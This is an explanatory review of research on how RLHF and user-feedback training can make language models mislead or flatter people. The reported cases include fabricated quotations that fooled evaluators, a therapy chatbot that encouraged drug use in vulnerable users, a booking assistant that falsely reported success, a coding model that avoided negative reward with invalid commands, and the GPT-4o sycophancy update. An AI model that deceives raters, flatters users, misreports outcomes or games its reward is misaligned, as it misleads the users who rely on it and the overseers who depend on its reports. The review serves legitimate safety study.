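The judge also had help beyond the story itself. The new prompts describe a system that marks quotations as verified if they match the story word for word, and tell the judge not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were among the original model's most effective tactics, so this alone could have reduced the reward for misleading arguments.

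The repair covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programs, and no people judged the repaired model's answers, so we don't know whether its remaining mistakes became easier or harder to catch. Accuracy could improve while each mistake became more convincing. The repair raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. If the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, wrong answers that people approve would fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%. Users would be better off overall, but they would catch a smaller share of the errors that remained.

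The programming result has also held up better than the question-answering one. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could help explain the poor readability. But in the first version of their critique, posted in December 2025, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect.

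### The reply on realistic supervision

That posting included a response from the original researchers. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor. They argued that a judge without the article is realistic, since people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. They added that widely used training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They still considered the result unintended because they had never prompted a model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

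The point about supervision has some merit, since raters often lack the time to check an answer and the three-minute limit imitates that. But the evaluators in the study could at least search the passage for a quotation, while the reward model could not check anything. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier research the reply cites, the judges could not see the full text but had other aids, such as opposing arguments and verified quotations.

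The reply is less convincing about the policy, because a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. Companies with small budgets may do this by accident, but any developer who noticed would want to fix it, because the model could not otherwise learn the task.

The paper also describes its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with studies that build in flaws. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the missing information. This is slightly too strong, since an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. But the list also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out the set-up from the appendix.

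"Unintended" describes the particular tricks the models learned better than it describes the conditions that rewarded them. Nobody appears to have wanted the model to invent quotations, but the researchers chose a judge that could not see the evidence, and in the programming task they built the reward around a weakness they had observed in evaluators.

### What the ablation leaves open

The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that undoes some changes to isolate their effect. They kept the newer model and the new prompts, but shortened the policy's stories again and hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the newer model and prompts would not have reached 72% without the restored story.

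They also report that reward hacking disappeared in this run, even with the original faults back in place, and take this as a sign that the original result was fragile. However, they define reward hacking here as a rise in training reward combined with a fall in true accuracy. Their notes on the graphs say that the reward scale differs between runs and that the reward curves show only that the reward rose. If this also holds for the ablation, the model earned more reward without getting better at the task, since its accuracy stayed near 50%.

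Wen and colleagues had set out to find that pattern. They define reward hacking as improving on the training reward but not on correctness, even if correctness doesn't fall. The ablation looks like reward hacking by their definition, but not by that of Chandna and colleagues.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that almost no proxy meets this standard when every possible policy is allowed. Unhackability is a property of a pair of rewards, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular training run went wrong.

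Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that does apply to a single run. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than under the base policy. The ablation fails the second condition if accuracy did not fall. The original run narrowly meets it, since accuracy fell by about two points. But the original run may fail the first condition, because its reward model never saw the story and so may have given scores unrelated to correctness. By this definition, such a reward was never a reasonable proxy, which is close to Chandna and colleagues' complaint.

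To find out whether raters are swayed, it is more useful to measure how well the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it, and counts a decline during training as reward hacking. The evaluators in the original study clearly got worse at this, since their verdicts became less accurate under all three rewards. Nobody has made the same measurement for the ablation, so we cannot tell whether its arguments would have misled people.

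### A judge who can see part of the quality

The faulty set-up is an extreme case, and Kenton and colleagues studied a milder one. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller and weaker Gemini model as the judge. Both models could read the whole problem. The judge's verdicts determined the training reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only to track accuracy.

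Accuracy first rose to a peak of about 73%, so the model did learn some mathematics from the judge's approval. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The model had begun to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its outputs also included commentary written as if by the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

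A model can therefore learn to mislead a judge even when it has everything it needs to answer correctly. The hacking came faster when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length. When they added a critic trained to point out errors in each solution, the judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques.

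The judge was a language model, and a person would probably not be persuaded by a solution that includes a claim that the judge is convinced. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general mechanism than for any estimate of how far people can be misled.

### Persuasiveness as the only thing left to select

The human results in the original study still hold as observations. People who had the passage and an incentive to be right approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. No person took part in the reinforcement learning, and the general reward model was trained on other people's votes on other questions, yet the arguments it scored highly also persuaded these readers. The re-examination changes the explanation of why training led the model towards such arguments.

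Selection can favour correct answers only if correctness affects the reward. In the question-answering task, most of the policy's answers were guesses, and the reward model could not distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones. But some arguments still sounded better than others, and training made those more common. This is close to the earlier calculation in which the rater could barely perceive quality, except that the reward model here detected even less of it. Training could favour persuasive answers without the policy preferring persuasion to truth, because the reward depended almost entirely on persuasiveness.

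Before blaming RLHF in general for a misleading model, a developer should check whether the model had the information needed to answer and whether the judge had enough to assess the answer. If only the model lacked information, a well-informed judge can still penalise invented evidence but cannot teach the model facts it has no access to. If only the judge lacked information, the model may be able to answer correctly but will get little reward for it. The second situation is probably common outside the laboratory. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that the difference between looking sourced and being sourced shows only when someone checks, which is the laborious step.

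The experiment is a poor basis for estimating how often RLHF misleads people when both the model and the judge are well informed. The only rerun under such conditions made the model much more accurate, but did not test its answers on people. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that deployed systems trained on user feedback have misled people. They question how much the incentive affects models trained on feedback from paid annotators. The obvious test would be to repeat the human study with the repaired model, particularly if the evaluators judged wrong answers it gave to the same questions before and after training.

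## Judging the evidence from persuasion and user feedback

Wen and colleagues used people only to judge the finished model. In other studies, the reactions of real or simulated people determined which outputs were selected, and OpenAI used users' reactions to shape a model that hundreds of millions of people were using. Some researchers told their models to persuade before selection began, so the persuasive replies can't be credited to selection alone. In one study, any influence had to come from selection, but language models played the people.

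### Picking the reply most likely to change a mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a language model for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They could therefore measure how the model's outputs changed people's opinions without inferring it from approval ratings.

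The second experiment compared two ways of building on earlier successes, imitation and selection by a reward model. For imitation, the researchers fine-tuned two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. For selection, they trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to move their opinion most.

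Selection by the reward model added 2.32 percentage points of opinion change. It raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Imitation added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

Imitation failed even though keeping the most persuasive dialogues and training on them is also a form of selection. How far someone's opinion moves in one conversation depends heavily on the person and on chance, so the top dialogues probably included many ordinary ones with unusually persuadable participants. This is the regressional problem again. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of conversations can average out much of that noise before it selects any outputs.

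The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best evidence that selecting on people's reactions can make a model's outputs more persuasive, but the selection was not blind. The researchers told every model to persuade, usually with a named strategy such as storytelling or giving facts. The reward model then chose among a dozen attempts to follow the same instruction. The smaller model had about two-thirds of its effect without this selection, so selection strengthened an aim that the researchers had supplied. The reward model had also learned how people respond to arguments, so only the final step of picking the highest score was blind.

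In closed models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the same procedure added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have varied less, leaving the reward model less to choose from. The Price equation predicts a smaller effect in that case, since selection can only act on variation.

### More claims, and slightly fewer true ones

In the open models, the selected replies made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, but the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.89 points without making the models noticeably more persuasive.

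The evidence is against the idea that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, its inaccurate claims became more common, but its persuasive effect did not rise (it fell by 0.73 points, which could be chance). AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute that took part in the research, suggests that a model trying to supply many facts may run out of reliable ones, which would make the errors a by-product of saying more.

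The number of claims probably explains only a small part of the reward model's gain in opinion change. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. If the same rate applies here, the 1.15 extra claims in the selected replies would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. That rate comes from comparing replies to different instructions, so it may not hold among replies to the same instruction. Still, most of the gain seems to come from features nobody has identified, so we cannot say whether the selected replies gave people better reasons or swayed them in some other way.

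### A rival who can answer back

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also selected arguments for persuasiveness, and found that this could help people reach the truth. They used questions from QuALITY, the dataset in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The arguing models could read the story each question was about, but the judges could not. In a debate, two copies of a model defended opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it.

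To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated several versions of each and kept the one that a second language model predicted the judge would find most convincing. Like the judge, this second model had no access to the story or the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, picked the correct answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive, but less often as the single advisers did.

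The same filter had opposite effects on accuracy. In a debate, selection improved the arguments on both sides, but improved the argument for the correct answer more. A rival can point out what a false argument leaves out, and the text supplies better evidence for the truth. With a single adviser, selection helped the wrong answer more. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so arguments for incorrect answers had more room to improve.

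| Help available to the judge | Human judges correct | Language-model judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, best of 16 arguments | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters, best of 16 arguments | 88% | 76% |

The human judges saw only arguments that had been chosen over 15 others. The results therefore show that people judge well when debaters are persuasive, but not that they judge better as debaters become more persuasive. The judges also did better with a single adviser than with no help, even though the adviser defended a wrong answer half the time.

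Debate helped partly because the judges could trust quotations that a separate program had verified. More persuasive debaters used more of these quotations, so selecting for persuasiveness also favoured information about the truth. When the researchers removed the quotations, the language-model judge became less accurate in both formats. Khan and colleagues accept that without verification a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

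Most chatbot users have no second adviser arguing the other side and no tool for checking quotations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested models arguing for true and false claims in ordinary conversation. When people were unsure of their view, true and false arguments persuaded them equally well. False arguments did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of answers were both confident and correct. The study did not select for persuasiveness, but it suggests that selection based on an isolated user's judgment would do little to favour the truth.

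### Simulated users who reward bad advice

All the models discussed so far had instructions to argue for something. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether selection could produce harmful influence in a model that began with almost none. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and new behaviour could come only from random variation in its answers.

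The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. In the second, users asked for help with a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, users wondered whether to try something risky for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

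In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a language model rated its answers from the user's point of view. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth. They then trained the chatbot on these with KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs. The next round used the updated model.

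Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The political chatbot, which was fairly sycophantic from the start, came to agree with even the most extreme views. Similar changes appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which selection could not spread a feature that no answer had. At the start, the model only had to be slightly more supportive in some answers than in others. If the more supportive answers got better ratings, training moved the model in that direction, and the next round offered more extreme answers to choose from. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences of this kind.

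The experiment's weakness is that the researchers designed many of the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the direction of the change is unsurprising. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting about trying something risky is unrealistic, because simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and then tended to rate the chatbot well. The experiment's contribution is to show that, given ratings that favoured harm, random variation and a standard training method were enough to undo much of the model's safety training.

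### Encouragement for one user in fifty

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The background text implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Only the vulnerable users rewarded encouragement to take drugs.

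Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the text no longer called those users gullible, presumably because other details distinguished the two groups.

The rarity of vulnerable users offers little protection because a language model can give different answers to different prompts. If it had to answer everyone the same way, the ratings of the 98% who disliked harmful advice would outweigh the rest. Instead, selection can act almost separately on the prompts of vulnerable users, who reliably give encouragement a good rating. The number of these conversations therefore matters more than their share. In a round of 5,000 conversations, 2% is still 100 examples.

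Targeting also meets the earlier test, because the system's output depends on information about the rater, whatever this implies about the model's internal representations. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators would be harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer. Selection can then favour only outputs that sway annotators in general. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have far more information about the user giving feedback.

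A developer could easily miss a change of this kind. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed even when all the users had been vulnerable. With 2% vulnerable users, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

### Safety data, filters and a subtler sales technique

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. But in the therapy setting it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could have made developers more confident in a model that was still giving dangerous advice.

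The second remedy was to filter out conversations that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful before each training step. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a longer one based on a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

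The filter failed partly because it did not recognise some of the harmful behaviour in the booking and risk-taking settings. When it removed conversations in which the booking assistant lied about a failed booking, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, so that it did not have to admit the error. The filter rarely flagged this. The calculation for flattery that escapes a detector had the same result, except that here the undetected behaviour also took a new form.

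In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected harmful conversations well, but the model still learned to produce them. It had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter classified as harmless. Among these, the slightly worse answers seem to have earned better ratings, and the model went further in that direction than any of its training examples. A method that only selects among existing answers, such as best-of-N, cannot do this. Training changed the model that produced the answers, so the "causal" label fits this case better.

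This also suggests that developers could make better use of the filter by applying it to the finished chatbot's answers. In those two settings, it could block most of the harmful answers before a user saw them, but it would not help where it cannot detect the harm.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience instead of an individual user. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, an audience of 20 simulated people compared two messages, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the one the majority preferred. The prompts asked for messages that would appeal to the audience but stay true to the source, so the researchers set the aim of winning people over but never asked for deception.

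In a second method, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. This trained it directly on the audience's views, whereas the first method only kept the winning messages. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for signs of harm.

| Harm, as a share of messages | Model | Before | After keeping winners | After also predicting thoughts |
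|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign speeches | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Most of the harm rates rose, and the two methods had similar effects on average. Training on the winning outputs was therefore enough to increase harm, without also teaching the models about the audience. But the changes were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while disinformation in Llama's posts fell.

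The audience was also unusual, because its members had biographies of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou used plain demographic profiles instead, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In the one test with real people, participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The analysis treated these choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests. It still indicates that some of what appealed to the simulated customers also appealed to real people.

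Misrepresentation cannot explain that preference. It rose from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's pitches after training, so a sample of 49 would contain about one misleading pitch from either version. Nobody tested whether the audience preferred a pitch because of its false claims, which may simply have accompanied livelier writing, as silver accompanied gold in Price's example. El and Zou have shown that competition can slightly increase misrepresentation, but they have not shown that misrepresentation helps to win customers.

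### Hearts from real users

Some companies have published results from running this kind of selection on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn the "Love" reactions that users could leave on its messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and gave it a moderate weight in one version and a heavy weight in another. They randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to the original. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

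The more weight the researchers gave to predicted Love reactions, the more such reactions the chatbot received. They report that training mainly changed its personality, but the most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, probably because people leave a heart on a warm goodbye, much as they would return a friend's farewell. If so, the developers had mistaken a social reply for a rating, and the goodbye may not have changed anyone's judgment of the chatbot.

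A model trained on real users' behaviour can also earn undeserved reward without exploiting their judgment. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trained its model Composer on interactions with its customers. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Both tricks exploited how Cursor calculated the reward, and neither required customers to think better of the result.

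### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case involved far more people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

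OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes could still favour flattery when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 1 point above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the user ratings have 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. If a developer instead splits the weight equally between the main signal and a new signal that scores both answers the same, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points lower. But if the developer adopts both changes, leaving the main signal with only 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

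Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch the update. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead based on the users' response. This was the same kind of evidence that had been used in training, and if people approve of flattery, asking them which version they prefer will not reveal that a model has become more flattering.

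By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised a problem. That night it removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled back the whole update, so we can't tell from the rollback which part was responsible. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it has published no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also saw signs that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though not generally. Memory would allow information about a particular user to affect the answer, but the evidence is too weak to call the behaviour targeted.

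GPT-4o's influence on people had also changed before this. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two earlier versions, from August 2024 and March 2025. The later one moved opinions 3.50 points further, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The cause must lie in OpenAI's later training, but the company has not disclosed what that involved, so this comparison is also weak evidence about user feedback.

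OpenAI kept training on users' reactions, but said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when users liked it. The last change is probably the most useful, since it allows other evidence to overrule approval. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch advice that turns out badly but may not catch flattery. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful.

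### Ranking the cases

The cases can be ranked by how closely they resemble real product use, and by how much of the influence would not have occurred without selection. The second ranking excludes any influence that the researchers asked for.

| Case | Whose reactions counted | Realism | Debt to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | 1st | 4th, but uncertain |
| Love reactions | Users of a chatbot | 2nd | 2nd |
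| Hackenburg and colleagues | Paid participants | 3rd | 5th |
| Khan and colleagues | A language model, with people judging the results | 4th | 6th |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | 5th | 3rd |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | 6th | 1st |

The study by Williams and colleagues ranks first for how much of the behaviour came from selection, because their model gave almost no harmful advice before training in most settings. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of selection most precisely, but it ranks near the bottom because most of the persuasion came from the instructions. GPT-4o's place is a guess. Nobody seems to have asked for flattery, which suggests that much of it came from selection, but OpenAI changed too many things at once for anyone to measure how much.

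Apart from the Love experiment, the more realistic cases tend to owe less to selection, or it is unclear how much selection contributed. The Love experiment was realistic and tested the effect of selection, because it randomly assigned real users and varied the weight on their reactions. But it counted reactions and did not measure whether users' beliefs or judgments had changed. A company could test this by running the same experiment with thumbs-up data and asking independent experts to judge a sample of the answers. If users' ratings rose with the weight on thumbs-up data while the experts' ratings fell, that would show that selection had favoured answers that sway real people.

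## Finding out whether anything in the system models the rater

A developer who finds that a chatbot sways people will want to know whether it does so from habit or by predicting their reactions. A penalty on flattery may be enough to stop a flattering habit, but a system that predicts its raters' reactions could switch to something else they like. Biology has clear examples of organisms that influence others but cannot reason.

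### Signals with no mind behind them

Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* offer insects no nectar. Their flowers smell very similar to the sex pheromone of certain female bees, and males carry pollen from flower to flower as they try to mate with them. An orchid has no nervous system with which to represent a bee. Plants whose scent attracted more males produced more seed, and over many generations the scent came to match what the males respond to.

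A common cuckoo chick, alone in a reed warbler's nest, needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers but has only one mouth to show. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, put a blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in the nest instead. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, but roughly as much when a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's rapid calls. The calls therefore increased feeding independently of the chick's size.

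Dawkins and Krebs (1978) generalised from such cases in *Animal signals: information or manipulation?* Biologists had often treated signals as a way for animals to share information. Dawkins and Krebs argued that selection favours any signal that makes the receiver act in the sender's interest, whether or not the signal is accurate. Their argument does not require the sender to intend this.

A receiver's bias can be older than the signal that exploits it. Male túngara frogs call with a whine and sometimes add short "chucks", which females prefer. In *Sexual selection and signal evolution*, Ryan and Rand (1993) tested females of a related species whose males never chuck. These females also preferred their own males' call when the researchers added chucks to it. Ryan uses the term sensory exploitation for cases where a signal spreads because it fits a bias that receivers already had. People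 likewise trusted assured speakers long before there were chatbots, so selection only has to favour outputs that exploit that tendency.

### Why receivers resist, and why raters may not

Receivers can evolve too. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon nearly 40% of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks that hatch in their nests, according to *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003). The more often a signal fools receivers, and the more each mistake harms them, the greater the advantage of receivers that ignore it or learn to tell real signals from fake ones.

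Ignoring a signal has its own price, however. Suppose a fraction f of the scents a male bee meets come from orchids, each wasted visit costs him C, and each real female is worth B. Ignoring the scent altogether pays only if

f × C > (1 − f) × B.

Some orchids attract male insects by imitating the scent of females. If a mating benefits a male 100 times as much as a wasted visit harms him, he would do better by ignoring all such scents only if orchids produced more than 99% of them. Exploitation can therefore last indefinitely if it does little harm and the signal is usually accurate. A rater who trusts a confident tone is in a similar position as long as confident answers are usually correct.

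Fairy-wrens are under pressure to avoid being fooled because a fooled wren loses a breeding attempt. RLHF doesn't automatically put similar pressure on annotators, who usually get paid and move on to the next comparison even when they are fooled. A reward model is even more vulnerable, because it stays fixed while the policy trains against it. Fresh comparisons, better-informed raters and audits can make the system harder to fool, but the developer has to arrange them.

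### Four cases to separate

Here, a system models the rater if it internally represents how a rater will react and uses that representation to choose its output. Four arrangements can look alike from outside, and only the last clearly meets this definition.

| Case | What it involves | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | A feature that works on most raters | The output stays the same when information about the rater changes |
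| Reward model | A prediction of raters' choices, made during training | It is a separate part of the training system |
| Sensitivity to users | A distinction between kinds of user | The output changes with cues about the user |
| Beliefs about the grader | A prediction of what will earn approval | The output follows new information about what the grader rewards |

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates a fixed habit with a circuit that makes an AI more likely to pick up trash when trash is near. If picking up trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even though the circuit contains nothing about reward. In the same way, training could strengthen a circuit that makes answers sound confident. Redwood contrasts such habits with a "motivation", which favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to a certain result.

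One way to tell the two apart is to remove the reason for the behaviour and see whether it stops. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" this way. Nostalgebraist finds it easy to get Claude Opus to recognise that a user dislikes how it makes work look more successful than it is, but nearly impossible to get it to stop, whereas a system trying to please that user would have stopped.

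That test can miss a model that ignores the user because it is trying to satisfy some other judge. In the discussion below the post, nostalgebraist accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The dispute is over how much of their everyday behaviour this explains.

**A reward model.** This does predict raters, but it normally stays behind when the developer releases the policy. It leaves a trace, though. Reversing the earlier formula for the ideal RLHF policy, for two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, gives

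r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(new A / old A) − log(new B / old B)],

where "new A" and "old A" are answer A's probabilities after and before training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built DPO on this relationship, and gave *Direct Preference Optimization* the subtitle *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. In the earlier example where flattery rose from 5% to 51%, training multiplied the odds of flattery by about 20. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, and multiplying it by β, which was 1/3, recovers flattery's one-point advantage.

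Somebody with both versions of the model can work out what the raters liked, much as a biologist can infer a bee's tastes from an orchid's scent. That doesn't show that the policy consults a prediction of the rater when it answers, since the orchid doesn't use the information its scent gives the biologist.

A policy that gives different answers to different kinds of user must at least distinguish between them. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues encouraged harmful behaviour only in vulnerable users. It gave different answers to two versions of the same user that differed only in character traits.

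A very simple mechanism can make such a distinction. Langmore and colleagues moved bronze-cuckoo chicks from fairy-wren nests to those of another host, the buff-rumped thornbill, and within days the chicks' begging calls had changed to resemble a young thornbill's. A chick could do this by repeating whatever calls brought food, without any idea of what the host perceives.

The tactics a policy can learn also depend on whom it can observe. It usually cannot observe paid annotators, so it can learn only tactics that work on them on average. Williams and colleagues note an exception in work by Anthropic, where the annotators chatted with the model themselves. Their messages could reveal something about each annotator, and training could then favour different approaches for different people.

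Williams and colleagues also gave a version of the therapy chatbot a hidden scratchpad in which to reason before answering. There, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers call the result "motivated reasoning" and caution that such notes may not reflect how the model reaches its answers. Although the notes look like planning, the model may have been rationalising a habit it would have followed anyway, since training had used no scratchpad and rewarded only the answers.

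A system has beliefs about the rater if it represents what the rater rewards and uses that information to choose its output. "Belief" here means stored information that affects what the system does, and it need not imply consciousness. If that information changes, the behaviour should change with it, even in a direction that training never rewarded.

### Whether success requires a model

It can seem obvious that a system that reliably wins approval must have some model of the people who give it. The best-known argument for this kind of claim is a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970).

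In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy, which is zero when the outcome never varies. Suppose the best regulator sometimes responded to one state with two actions that had different outcomes. It could then reduce the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome was already more common. So any actions that it mixes must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them at no cost. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state in the same way:

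R = h(S).

Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system, but it need not contain any information about the system's state. Suppose the state is whether a rater is a novice or an expert, the action is the tone of an answer, and both kinds of rater approve of a confident tone and disapprove of a hesitant one. A chatbot that always sounds confident is then a perfect regulator. Its h gives the same action for both kinds of rater, so it counts as a "model" of them even though it doesn't distinguish between them. A chatbot that always sounds hesitant would be an equally good regulator, because universal disapproval is just as predictable as universal approval.

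John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) proves a result closer to the original theorem's title. In his version, the regulator must store its observations in a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best performance on all of them must contain the probabilities of the system's possible states given those observations, which a single task would not require.

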